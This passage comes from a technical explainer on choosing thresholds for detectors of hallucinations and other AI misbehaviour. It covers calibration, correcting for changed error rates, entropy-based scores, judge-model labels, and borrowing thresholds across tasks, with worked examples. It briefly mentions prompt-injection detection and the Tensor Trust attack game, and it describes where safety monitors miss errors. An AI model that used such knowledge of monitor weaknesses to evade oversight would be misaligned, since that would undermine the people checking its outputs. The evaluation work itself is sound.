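The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the scores are calibrated. In the invented set of 100 answers, the scores add up to 40, but only 30 answers are wrong. The next table compares the estimated and actual F1, and includes the earlier example in which an update squares every score.

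| Flag original scores of at least | Estimate from original scores | Estimate from squared scores | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | **0.67** | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | **0.70** | 0.62 | **0.65** |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 (everything) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The original scores lead to the right threshold but overstate its F1. The squared scores lead to a stricter threshold, though its F1 is almost as high here. Worse calibration can do much more damage. In the *HalluScan* results described earlier, the sums would predict 5 to 20 wrong answers per 100 in a range of scores where the true number was 39 to 69. The developer would conclude that these answers were mostly safe.

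*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about estimates from uncalibrated probabilities. It adjusts the probabilities separately for each measure and each class until the estimates match the actual results. Finding those adjustments requires labelled examples.

Calibration can also fail when the questions change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate how often a safety classifier's verdicts are wrong by averaging each verdict's estimated probability of being wrong. This needs no new labels as long as the probabilities stay calibrated to current traffic. In their tests the average calibration error was only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, but they had fitted the probabilities on labelled examples of the same kind. When traffic drifts, their method is to label new cases and refit the probabilities.

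*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves calibration without labels by using a second model as a reference. Language models usually become more capable but more overconfident in the later stages of training, so the earlier base model can be less accurate but better calibrated. If the two models' probabilities can't both be calibrated, the method changes the stronger model's probabilities by the smallest amount that makes them compatible with the reference.

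For example, suppose the stronger model gives a probability of 10% for half of all cases and 70% for the other half, for an average of 40%. If a calibrated reference always gives 50%, at least one of the stronger model's two probabilities must be wrong. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, raises 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%, bringing the average to 50%. This correction assumes only that the reference is calibrated and doesn't require any outcomes.

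In tests on 8-billion-parameter models from three families, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 40% on common benchmarks. Kong and colleagues cite two other recent methods that also use the base model for this purpose. The approach looks promising for setting thresholds without labels, but the tests used multiple-choice questions and measured calibration and accuracy, not how well the method flags answers. A developer also needs a base model to compare with, which rules out many commercial models.

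### Correcting for a changed error rate

A developer may want to take scores calibrated on one task and use them on another where errors are more or less common. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a correction that estimates the new error rate from unlabelled data. Like Elkan's result on odds, it assumes that wrong and correct answers each keep their distribution of scores and only their proportions change.

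If the old error rate is π₀ and the new one is π₁, the odds for each score become:

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1−π₁)] / [π₀/(1−π₀)]

Since π₁ is unknown, the software estimates it iteratively, using the procedure that *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes. It starts by assuming the error rate hasn't changed, adjusts every score, and takes the average of the adjusted scores as its new estimate. It then adjusts the original scores again using this estimate, takes a new average, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing.

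Suppose the insurer calibrated its detector on car insurance questions, where 30% of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the answers scored 0.75 and the rest 0.15. On the travel questions, 100 of 700 answers score 0.75 and the other 600 score 0.15. The uncorrected scores average 0.236, which is the first estimate of the error rate. The second pass gives 0.194, the third gives 0.167, and the estimate settles at 0.10. At that error rate, an answer that scores 0.75 has a 44% chance of being wrong, and one that scores 0.15 has a 4% chance.

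With its cut-off of 0.05, the insurer would have flagged all 700 answers before the correction, but would flag only the 100 with the higher score after it.

However, the same 700 scores, 100 at 0.75 and 600 at 0.15, could come from a task with far more errors. For example, 210 answers could be wrong, with only 56 of them given the high score. The correction would again estimate an error rate of 10%, although the real rate was 30%, because the two cases can't be told apart from unlabelled scores. The detector could miss this many errors if the model had learned outdated travel terms and repeated them confidently.

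The method can also estimate an error rate of zero, even when that looks impossible. On the car insurance questions, about 9% of correct answers scored 0.75. If fewer than 9% of the travel answers scored that high, even an error rate of zero would predict too many high scores, so the estimate would fall to zero and the insurer would treat every answer as safe.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the estimate converges to the true rate only if the original scores are fully calibrated and the classifier is reasonably accurate. Ordinary calibration methods may not be good enough. The 2019 paper on bias-corrected calibration found that temperature scaling, a common method that rescales all of a model's scores by one number, left average predictions that differed systematically from the true proportions, even when the data had not changed. The correction would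 wrongly treat that difference as a change in the error rate. Guo and colleagues found that the correction did not help when applied to detectors of AI misbehaviour.

### Comparing answers with a reference distribution

A developer can also check whether a new answer looks unusual compared with past ones. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* does this with token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when many are plausible.

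The method pools the token entropies from a set of reference answers. For each new answer, it computes the average and highest token entropy, then finds the share of reference entropies at or below each value. The risk score is the square root of the product of these two shares, with higher scores indicating greater risk. If the average is at or above 80% of the reference entropies and the highest is at or above 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89.

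In the supervised version, the reference contains only answers that a person or a language model has marked correct. The unsupervised version uses all past answers, including wrong ones. The researchers prove that this can shift the shares by at most the fraction of reference tokens that come from wrong answers, plus a sampling error. This is a weak guarantee when errors are common. If wrong answers supply 27% of the tokens, a share of 0.60 could in principle be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.87, even with unlimited data.

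In practice, the contamination hardly mattered. The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions, generally with 500 answers per combination, and used a language model to mark the answers. Error rates ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. For the two models whose results the paper prints side by side, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the unsupervised version's AUROC was within 0.002 of the supervised version's on every set.

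The labels made little difference because the token entropies of wrong and correct answers had similar distributions. The largest gap between their cumulative shares had a median of 0.10. If 27% of the tokens come from wrong answers, adding them to the reference moves each cumulative share by at most about 0.27 × 0.10, or 0.03.

The unsupervised version ranked answers only modestly well, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.79 for the same two models. Average token entropy alone had an AUROC within about 0.02 of the unsupervised version's on every set. The researchers built the reference and tested the score on the same answers, so the results don't show how well a reference built from earlier answers works on new ones.

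These results concern ranking, and the method still needs a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 won't necessarily flag 5% of correct answers, even though the paper describes its scores as comparable across models and tasks without recalibrating the threshold. One reason is that answers differ in length. If tokens were independent, as the paper's theory assumes, the highest token entropy in a correct answer would exceed the reference's 95th percentile 40% of the time for a 10-token answer and 92% of the time for a 50-token answer. A long correct answer can therefore look riskier than a short one on this part of the score.

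The paper suggests choosing the threshold from a receiver operating characteristic curve, for example by capping the false-alarm rate, but this requires labels. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* also requires labels, since it adjusts a constant empirically to meet a false-alarm rate of 10%.

If a developer has a set of answers known to be correct, they could set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those answers' scores, which would give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Without labels, the developer has to use the 95th percentile of scores for all past answers, and the software will flag about 5% of them. The statistical test then flags a fixed share of answers, with the same limits on precision and recall as other methods that do so.

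Like entropy over meanings, the method can't detect errors the model makes confidently. The researchers also say the test is weak for answers of fewer than ten tokens, which would include many of the insurer's shortest replies.

### Labels from another model

A developer can ask a second language model to judge each answer, then tune the threshold using those judgements as if they were real labels. This is more flexible than the other procedures because the developer can choose any goal, such as the highest F1 or the lowest cost. But the judge's mistakes affect the threshold.

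Suppose a judge marks 90% of wrong answers as wrong, but also 5% of correct ones. If 30% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it marks 305 as wrong, 270 of them correctly. If only 2% are wrong, it marks 67 as wrong, 18 of them correctly. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the answers it marks as wrong are correct.

The earlier detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If 2% of answers are wrong and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the detector will flag only about 24 of the 67 answers that the judge marks as wrong, so its recall will appear to be 0.36 instead of 0.80. A developer aiming for a recall of 0.80 would lower the threshold a long way without needing to.

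If the judge and the detector miss the same errors, the bias runs the other way and the recall estimate is too high. For example, if the judge and the assistant both learned last year's travel terms, the judge will approve answers based on them, and those answers won't be labelled as errors. Asaria and colleagues reduced a related risk by choosing a judge from a different family from the models it was marking, although models from different families can still learn the same false information.

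*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared human labels with labels from seven language models acting as judges and from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer. The similarity measures needed their own thresholds, which the researchers chose by testing every cut from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 against human labels. A developer who replaces human labels with similarity scores would therefore still have to set a threshold without human labels, and would also need reference answers. The comparison doesn't measure how a detector would perform with a threshold tuned on a judge's labels.

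Even a correct estimate of the error rate isn't enough to determine F1. As *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) points out, the share of flagged answers and the share of wrong answers can both be known while their overlap remains unknown. If the software flags 26% of answers and 30% are wrong, the overlap could be anything from zero to 26% of all answers, so F1 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.93. "Weak labels", which are cheap but unreliable labels from rules or models, can narrow this range, and the paper's method reports the resulting bounds instead of a single number. An insurer could use these bounds to reject a threshold whose best possible F1 is too low, but choosing between two thresholds with overlapping ranges would still require some answers that the claims specialist has checked.

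## Borrowing a threshold from another labelled task

Suppose the travel insurer has 1,000 labelled answers about car insurance and tunes a threshold on them. The same threshold can fail on travel questions if their scores fall in a different range or if the error rate differs.

Suppose the invented set of 100 answers is about cars, and the developer flags scores of 0.5 or more, which catches 80% of the wrong answers. If every travel answer scored 0.2 lower than a comparable car answer, the same threshold would catch only 60% of the wrong ones, although the ranking and the AUROC would be the same. If right and wrong answers each kept the same distribution of scores but only 2% of travel answers were wrong, recall would stay at 80% but precision would fall from 55% to 5%.

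Which change matters depends on the goal that the developer tuned for.

| Goal | What has to be the same on both tasks |
|---|---|
| A given recall | the scores of wrong answers |
| A given false-alarm rate | the scores of correct answers |
| Lowest expected cost | the chance that an answer with a given score is wrong |
| Highest F1, or a given precision | the scores of wrong and correct answers, and the error rate |

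If the two tasks differ only in their error rate, a threshold tuned for recall on one still works on the other, but a threshold tuned to minimise expected loss doesn't, because an answer with the same score now has a different chance of being wrong.

### Average recall error

Bakman and colleagues tested borrowed thresholds with the 19 detectors mentioned earlier. The questions were trivia (TriviaQA), questions people typed into Google (NaturalQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The answers came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Three detectors need a model's internal activations or attention patterns, so only 16 could run on GPT-4o-mini. As before, they set each threshold on 500 labelled answers and measured its recall on 1,000 test answers, averaging over five random seeds.

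Their measure, average recall error, is the mean gap between the developer's target recall and the recall obtained. Here is an invented example with three targets.

| Recall aimed for | Recall obtained | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The average recall error is (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.057. Each gap counts as positive whether recall is too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Bakman and colleagues averaged over all targets from 0 to 1.

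The worst possible average gap between target and actual recall is 0.5, not 1. If every wrong travel answer scored higher than every wrong car answer, a threshold set on the car answers would always give a recall of 1 on the travel answers. The gap would fall steadily from 1 at a target of 0 to 0 at a target of 1, so it would average 0.5.

Choosing a target recall at random amounts to using the score of a random wrong car answer as the threshold. The average recall on travel questions is then the chance that a random wrong travel answer scores at least as high as a random wrong car answer. This chance is 50% if the two sets of scores match. If recall on travel questions is always above the target or always below it, an average recall error of 0.30 means the chance is 80% or 20%, respectively.

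### Results on trivia and maths

The next table gives the average recall error for eight of the detectors, with Llama-3-8B answering trivia questions.

| Detector | Threshold from trivia | From Google questions | From maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS (token probabilities weighted by importance) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Eccentricity (spread of sampled answers) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
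| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With a threshold from trivia, entropy over meanings and P(True) did equally well. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. With a threshold from maths, the error roughly doubled for entropy over meanings, to 0.073, and rose sevenfold for P(True), to 0.255. For INSIDE, which measures how widely the internal activations of five sampled answers spread, it rose from 0.040 to 0.295. A developer aiming for a recall of 0.80 with P(True) or INSIDE could end up far from it, and couldn't foresee this from the good results on trivia.

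The attention score is an even clearer case, with the lowest error of all 19 detectors when the threshold came from trivia and one of the highest when it came from maths. Bakman and colleagues define the score as a sum of terms, one for each token, so a difference in answer length could explain the shift. A fixed scale doesn't prevent the problem. One detector that averages the disagreement between samples on a scale from 0 to 1 still went from 0.041 to 0.169.

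Averaging over all the detectors available for each model gives the following errors.

| Model and test questions | Threshold from the same set | From Google questions | From the other kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.153 (maths) |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.109 (maths) |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.037 | not tested | 0.152 (trivia) |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 0.034 | not tested | 0.119 (trivia) |

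Borrowing a threshold between two sets of factual questions added little error on average, while borrowing between trivia and maths added much more in both directions. Bakman and colleagues conclude that the labelled answers should resemble those the detector will meet in use. They name entropy over meanings, MARS and eccentricity as the only detectors whose error never exceeded 0.10. In their figures, a version of eccentricity that scores each sampled answer separately also stayed below that limit, with a maximum error of 0.098.

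The evidence covers two older models and short questions, but newer tests on long answers also found that thresholds can be reused across similar tasks. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes detectors that score each claim in an answer separately. Using a threshold tuned on another dataset instead of the target dataset lowered performance by at most 0.028, with essentially no loss for one detector. Reusing one detector's threshold for another on the same dataset could fail badly, because the detectors produce different ranges of scores.

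### Why a borrowed threshold sometimes did better

For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, 10 of the 16 detectors had a lower error with a threshold from Google questions than with one from trivia. Seven did better even with a threshold from maths. The error for entropy over meanings was 0.060 with a threshold from trivia, 0.029 with one from Google questions and 0.045 with one from maths.

A likely reason is that a model that is good at trivia gives few wrong answers, and a threshold chosen for recall depends only on the scores of wrong answers. If GPT-4o-mini got 10% of the trivia questions wrong, the 500 labelled answers would include only 50 errors, and the threshold would depend heavily on which 50 they were.

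It is possible to estimate how large this effect would be. If wrong answers have the same distribution of scores in both sets, chance alone produces an average recall error of about

0.31 × √(1/n + 1/k)

where n is the number of wrong answers used to set the threshold and k is the number in the test set. (The standard deviation of a measured recall r is √(r(1−r)/n). The factor 0.31 comes from averaging the absolute error over all targets.) With 50 and 100 wrong answers, the result is 0.054, close to what many detectors scored with their own threshold. If half of the 500 Google answers were wrong, a threshold from them would give 0.037. A borrowed threshold can therefore win if the scores line up well and the other task has more errors to learn from.

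The maths results fit this explanation. With a threshold from maths, the errors were mostly near 0.02 for both models, which suggests there were plenty of wrong answers. On maths, a threshold from trivia improved none of GPT-4o-mini's 16 detectors and only one of Llama's 19, stated confidence.

### What a recall-only measure leaves out

A useless detector can have an average recall error near zero. If a detector scored answers at random, a threshold that flagged 80% of the wrong car answers would also flag about 80% of the wrong travel answers and about 80% of the correct answers. Average recall error shows only whether the threshold keeps its recall, so a developer also needs AUROC or a similar measure of how well the detector separates wrong answers from correct ones.

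Precision can also fall sharply while recall stays on target, as it did in the earlier examples when errors became rare. The average recall error would be zero if the wrong answers kept the same scores.

The average gives equal weight to every target, including a recall of 0.10, which few developers would want. It also weights overshooting the target the same as undershooting it. If the insurer aims to catch 80% of wrong answers, catching 90% means some extra checks at $2 each, while catching 70% means more misses at $40 each.

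A high average recall error doesn't always mean a threshold is bad. Suppose a detector gives every trivia answer a risk of 0.1 and every maths answer a risk of 0.6, and these are the true error rates. The scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the trivia errors and all of the maths errors. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.5 is still the right threshold for both tasks given these scores.

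LARS is a classifier that predicts whether an answer is reliable from the question, the answer and its token probabilities. Bakman and colleagues used a version trained on 18,000 examples from all three question sets, so it had already seen both maths and trivia questions. With GPT-4o-mini, its error was still 0.289 when a threshold was moved from maths to trivia and 0.395 when one was moved from trivia to maths, the highest in the study. This may be partly because a classifier that has learned that one task has more errors will tend to give that task's answers higher risk scores, so the same recall requires a different threshold.

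### Three domains with very different error rates

*HalluScan* measured F1 instead of recall. For each of six detectors, it tuned a threshold for F1 on one domain and applied it to all three domains in the benchmark. Four models answered 50 questions in each domain, giving 200 answers per domain. The models got 2.5% of the answers wrong on school science questions that need common sense, 74% on Google questions, and 93% on questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The next table gives the averages over the six detectors, with the F1 from flagging every answer added for comparison.

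| Threshold tuned on | F1 on common sense (2.5% wrong) | F1 on Google questions (74%) | F1 on misconceptions (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Google questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

*HalluScan* concludes that tuning by domain is essential because no single threshold can work across a 37-fold difference in error rates. The drop in F1 from 0.85 to 0.06 does not strongly support this, because most of it would occur even if the threshold worked equally well in both domains. A detector that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones everywhere would have an F1 of 0.88 at an error rate of 93% and 0.17 at 2.5%. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also warns against comparing F1 across its two datasets, because 53% of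 one was positive and 5.6% of the other.

A fair comparison applies different thresholds to the same domain. On common sense, the domain's own threshold gave an F1 of 0.19, while the borrowed ones gave 0.06. The other two domains could use each other's thresholds with no loss in F1, but the common-sense threshold cut their F1 by about half. This supports the narrower conclusion that a threshold tuned for F1 transfers poorly between a task with very few errors and one with very many.

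Even that gain looks small compared with the baseline of flagging everything. The thresholds from the two error-prone domains did about as well as this baseline on common sense, and worse than it on their own domains. Averaged over the three domains, tuning each threshold on its own domain gave an F1 of 0.62, the same as flagging everything.

The values of 0.82 and 0.85 are also too low for thresholds tuned on the same domain, because a full search should have at least matched the scores from flagging everything, which are 0.85 and 0.96. Perhaps the search didn't include thresholds low enough to flag everything. If both searches stopped at the same lower limit, that could explain why the two rows are identical to two decimals.

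The common-sense results depend on only five wrong answers, all from SmolLM2-1.7B. If a detector flagged 27 answers and caught three of the five, its F1 would be 0.19. Catching one more with one extra flag would raise F1 to 0.24, and catching one fewer with one fewer flag would lower it to 0.13. Since the other three models made no errors in this domain, a detector could also do well simply by giving SmolLM2's answers higher scores.

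The benchmark reversed the scores of three detectors, including entropy over meanings, before tuning any thresholds. Even then, the right direction varied by domain. After the reversal, entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.70 on common sense but 0.45 on misconceptions, where the original direction would have been slightly better. A detector based on a language-inference model had an AUROC of 0.62 on misconceptions but 0.41 on Google questions. In such cases, a developer who borrows a threshold may flag the safer answers.

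The reversal may occur only in small models like these, but F1 would have the same problem with larger models if error rates differed greatly between tasks.

### A misplaced threshold or a failed ranking

When a detector does badly on a new task, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the scores may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) ran an experiment that distinguishes these causes. They studied the related problem of detecting questions that a given passage doesn't answer. Unanswerable questions are the positives, and a high score means that a question is probably unanswerable.

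Their score, like the activation score that Armstrong and colleagues tested, measures how far a new question's activations lie along a direction. This direction is the average difference between the activations for unanswerable and answerable questions. The researchers computed many such directions, at different layers and positions in the text, and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. They then chose the threshold that came closest to perfect recall with no false alarms on 800 labelled validation examples.

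They did this for four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and also tested each direction on the other datasets. They first kept both the direction and the threshold, then kept the direction but retuned the threshold on validation examples from the new dataset. Half of the questions in every dataset were unanswerable, so differences in the share of positives can't explain the results.

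Retuning only the threshold improved results by between 2.7% and 23.7%, depending on the dataset. After retuning, performance was on average 2.6% below that of directions derived from the same dataset. The next table gives an example of the largest changes, using Llama-3-8B. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, and MuSiQue has questions that combine several facts.

| Direction from | Tested on | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
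|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | borrowed | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | retuned | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | borrowed | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | retuned | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

With SQuAD's threshold, the detector flagged nearly every MuSiQue question, leaving only 16% of the answerable ones unflagged. Retuning the threshold raised this share to 77%. F1 understates the improvement because flagging every question in a balanced dataset already gives 0.67. MuSiQue's threshold was too high for SQuAD, and the detector missed four out of five unanswerable questions. The threshold was the problem in both cases, since the detector's scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well.

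Borrowing a threshold didn't always hurt performance. On RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about newly written documents, F1 was about 0.92 with either SQuAD's threshold or a retuned one. With Llama and a direction from Google questions, the retuned threshold still flagged 71% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue, which doesn't fit the general pattern. The rule for choosing the threshold should normally have prevented so many false flags, so the figure may be an error.

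Retuning the threshold helped less when the score was weaker. When Lavi and colleagues also applied their directions to CREPE, a set of questions with false assumptions, retuning raised F1 from 36–46% to 59–62%. On SelfAware, where questions are unanswerable because they are subjective or lack a scientific consensus, F1 after retuning was 71–79%.

Sometimes no threshold can help, because the detector itself doesn't work on the new task. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a medical hallucination detector for the model BioMistral-7B was trained on artificially generated questions about medical research. It scored 0.954 on that dataset but 0.499 on medical exam questions, about the same as guessing.

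Changing the answering model can cause the same failure even if the questions stay the same. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), three detectors trained on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model did little better than chance on those of another. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a much smaller loss for its own detector, whose average AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.808 on models left out of training. *HALT* (2026), which presents a detector based on token probabilities, reports that the range of entropies differs between model families and recommends training a separate detector for each model.

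### Signs of a shift in unlabelled answers

Without labels, a developer can't retune a threshold but can compare the share of questions it flags on each task. The threshold tuned on SQuAD flagged 48% of questions there and 91% on MuSiQue. The one tuned on MuSiQue flagged 51% there and 9% on SQuAD. Changes this large are a reason to distrust a borrowed threshold, but they could also mean that the new task has more or fewer positives, and the developer can't tell which without labels.

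One way to try to correct the shift is to standardise the scores, by subtracting each task's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Bakman and colleagues did this to combine detectors with different scales, and it requires no correctness labels. It would fix the earlier example, in which every travel answer scored 0.2 too low.

But standardising also removes differences that come from the error rate. In the invented set of 100 answers, the average score is 0.40. If 80% of answers were wrong, and wrong and correct answers each kept the same distribution of scores, the average would rise to 0.57. Standardising would then raise a borrowed threshold of 0.5 to about 0.67 on the new task's original scale. The best policy on such a task is to flag nearly everything, but the higher threshold would reduce recall from 0.80 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.85 to 0.74.

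### Measuring the spread of thresholds

A developer with labels from several tasks can test how well a threshold transfers between them before using one on a new task. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, describe such a check for a commercial detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. They chose a universal threshold on pooled data from 16 public datasets to maximize F1 with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Then they found the threshold that gave the same false-alarm rate on each dataset, subtracted the universal threshold from each, and took the standard deviation of the differences. A small value suggests that the datasets need similar thresholds.

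The standard deviation misses any offset that all the tasks share, because subtracting the same number from every threshold doesn't change it. If every task needed a threshold 0.2 above the universal one, the standard deviation would be zero, but the root mean square of the differences from the universal threshold would be 0.2. To calculate the root mean square, the developer squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the square root.

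Some of the spread is noise. Goehausen and Sousa also tuned the threshold for F1 in five rounds on random splits of the same pooled data. The best thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.15, even though the splits did not differ in task. A developer can repeat this on random halves of each labelled set. If the thresholds vary as much within a task as between tasks, the spread is not evidence that the tasks need different thresholds. Very low false-alarm rates are especially noisy because, with 50 correct answers for example, a single false alarm is 2%.

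A wide spread of thresholds can also be harmless. Across those five rounds, F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, which suggests that few examples had scores near the threshold. Min and colleagues moved their 0.5 thresholds for the detector's scores and for the labels up or down by 0.05. Their results changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on four sets of maths and science problems, and by 3.4 on a set of finance questions. The developer should therefore measure how a universal threshold affects recall, false alarms or cost on each task, as well as how far apart the thresholds are.

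A threshold that works well on pooled data can work badly on an individual task. Goehausen and Sousa's universal threshold had an F1 of 97.4% on the pooled data, but 80.2% on one dataset with 125 samples and 74.6% on another with 400. Different thresholds raised those two scores to 91.9% and 83.6%. The researchers acknowledge that these gains are somewhat overstated, because they chose the thresholds on the same samples they used to measure F1.

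Leaving out one task at a time is the closest test of the insurer's plan. The developer sets a threshold using the other tasks, applies it to the one left out, and compares the result with the goal. In the invented example below, high scores mean risk and the goal is a recall of 0.80. The borrowed threshold is the average of the other three tasks' own thresholds.

| Task left out | Its own threshold | Borrowed threshold | Recall with the borrowed threshold |
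|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Home insurance | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Health insurance | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Public trivia set | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Including the trivia set raises the borrowed threshold for every kind of insurance. Without it, the standard deviation of the tasks' own thresholds falls from 0.11 to 0.02, and recall on the three insurance tasks is between 0.75 and 0.86. The insurer would do better to borrow a threshold of about 0.47 from its own products than to add the trivia data to get a larger sample.

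This test can reveal that a threshold transfers poorly, but it can't guarantee that one will work on travel questions. Three insurance tasks are a small sample, however many answers each contains, and travel may differ from all of them. The developer should also compare the tasks' error rates, because if they are all close to 30%, the test can't show how a threshold tuned for F1 or cost would perform where the error rate is 2%.

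## What a small labelled sample from the task adds

If the travel insurer's claims specialist labels even ten travel answers, the insurer can tune a threshold on the task itself instead of borrowing one. Guo and colleagues measured how much such a small sample helps. They tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities for ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, on outputs from five small open models. High scores mean risk, and an output that shows the misbehaviour counts as a positive. On 31 benchmarks, they asked Jev one standard yes/no question about each output and compared several ways of setting the threshold.

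| Threshold | Median F1 | Benchmarks where flagging everything did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.706 | 8 of 31 |
| Tuned on 10 labels | 0.793 | 4 of 31 |
| Tuned on 20 labels | 0.797 | 4 of 31 |
| Tuned on 50 labels (larger benchmarks only) | 0.803 | 2 of 26 |
| Cross-validated | 0.822 | 4 of 31 |
| Chosen on the test items themselves | 0.849 | not reported |

For the small samples, they drew the labelled items at random 200 times and measured F1 on the remaining items. For cross-validation, they split each benchmark in two, tuned the threshold on one half, measured F1 on the other, and swapped the halves. The benchmarks had between 31 and 300 items, so each cross-validated threshold used roughly 15 to 150 labels. Ten labels gave three quarters of the gain from cross-validation, and using 20 added almost nothing.

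### Where the gain came from

Individual benchmarks differ widely from the median. On one benchmark from Tensor Trust, a game in which attackers try to make a model grant them access, Jev's AUROC was 0.953 but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095. The scores ranked the cases well, but nearly all were below 0.5. A cross-validated threshold raised F1 to 0.928.

The gain also depended on where the labels came from.

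| Source of the labels | Benchmarks | F1 at 0.5 | F1, 10 labels | F1, cross-validated | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Language model as judge, not validated | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.595 |
| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.597 |
| Known to be defective | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.826 |

On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did as well as a tuned one. A label counts as validated if it follows directly from a known right answer, or if the researchers measured how well the scorer agrees with people. The median change per benchmark from tuning was a gain of 0.008 with cross-validation and a loss of 0.025 with ten labels. Eight benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss from tuning.

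Tuning can also fit the threshold to faulty labels. One benchmark was meant to test detection of answers that defer to a user's mistaken view, but its labels recorded only whether the answer was wrong, and 82% of the cases were positive. The tuned threshold had an F1 of 0.901, the same as flagging every answer.

Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labels. The case for doing so is weaker for hallucination than it is overall, because cross-validation raised median F1 only from 0.722 to 0.734 on the six hallucination benchmarks.

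### Calibrated overall but not on each task

When items from all the benchmarks were pooled, Jev's probabilities differed from the true rates by about 5 percentage points on average. Within a typical benchmark, the gap was 17 points. Small samples explain only part of this, since they would produce a gap of about 7 points even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

Calibration errors in opposite directions cancel out when the items are pooled. Suppose a detector gives 100 travel answers and 100 car answers a score of 0.3, meaning a 30% chance of being wrong, and 10 of the travel answers and 50 of the car answers are wrong. Together, 60 of the 200 are wrong, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But a developer who flags answers with at least a 20% chance of being wrong would flag all 100 travel answers, although only 10% of them are wrong.

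In Jev's case, the average score within a benchmark typically missed the share of positives by 12.5 points. The label-free correction for a changed error rate, which should help with this kind of problem, lowered median F1 from 0.706 to 0.690 when it started from the pooled average score of 0.34, and to 0.571 when it started from 0.5. Because the correction relies on the scores alone, on the Tensor Trust benchmark, where scores were low but 46% of cases were positive, it would probably estimate too few positives, lower the scores further and flag even fewer cases. A threshold tuned on labels avoids this mistake because the labels show which low-scoring cases are positive.

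### How ten labels can mislead

A threshold tuned on a few labels can overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of the sample. The two samples of ten below, from the invented set of 100 answers, have the same scores and differ in only two labels.

| Risk score | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 wrong | 1 wrong |
| 0.7 | 1 wrong | 1 correct |
| 0.5 | 2 correct | 1 wrong, 1 correct |
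| 0.3 | 1 wrong, 2 correct | 1 wrong, 2 correct |
| 0.1 | 3 correct | 3 correct |

The developer calculates F1 at each threshold and keeps the best.

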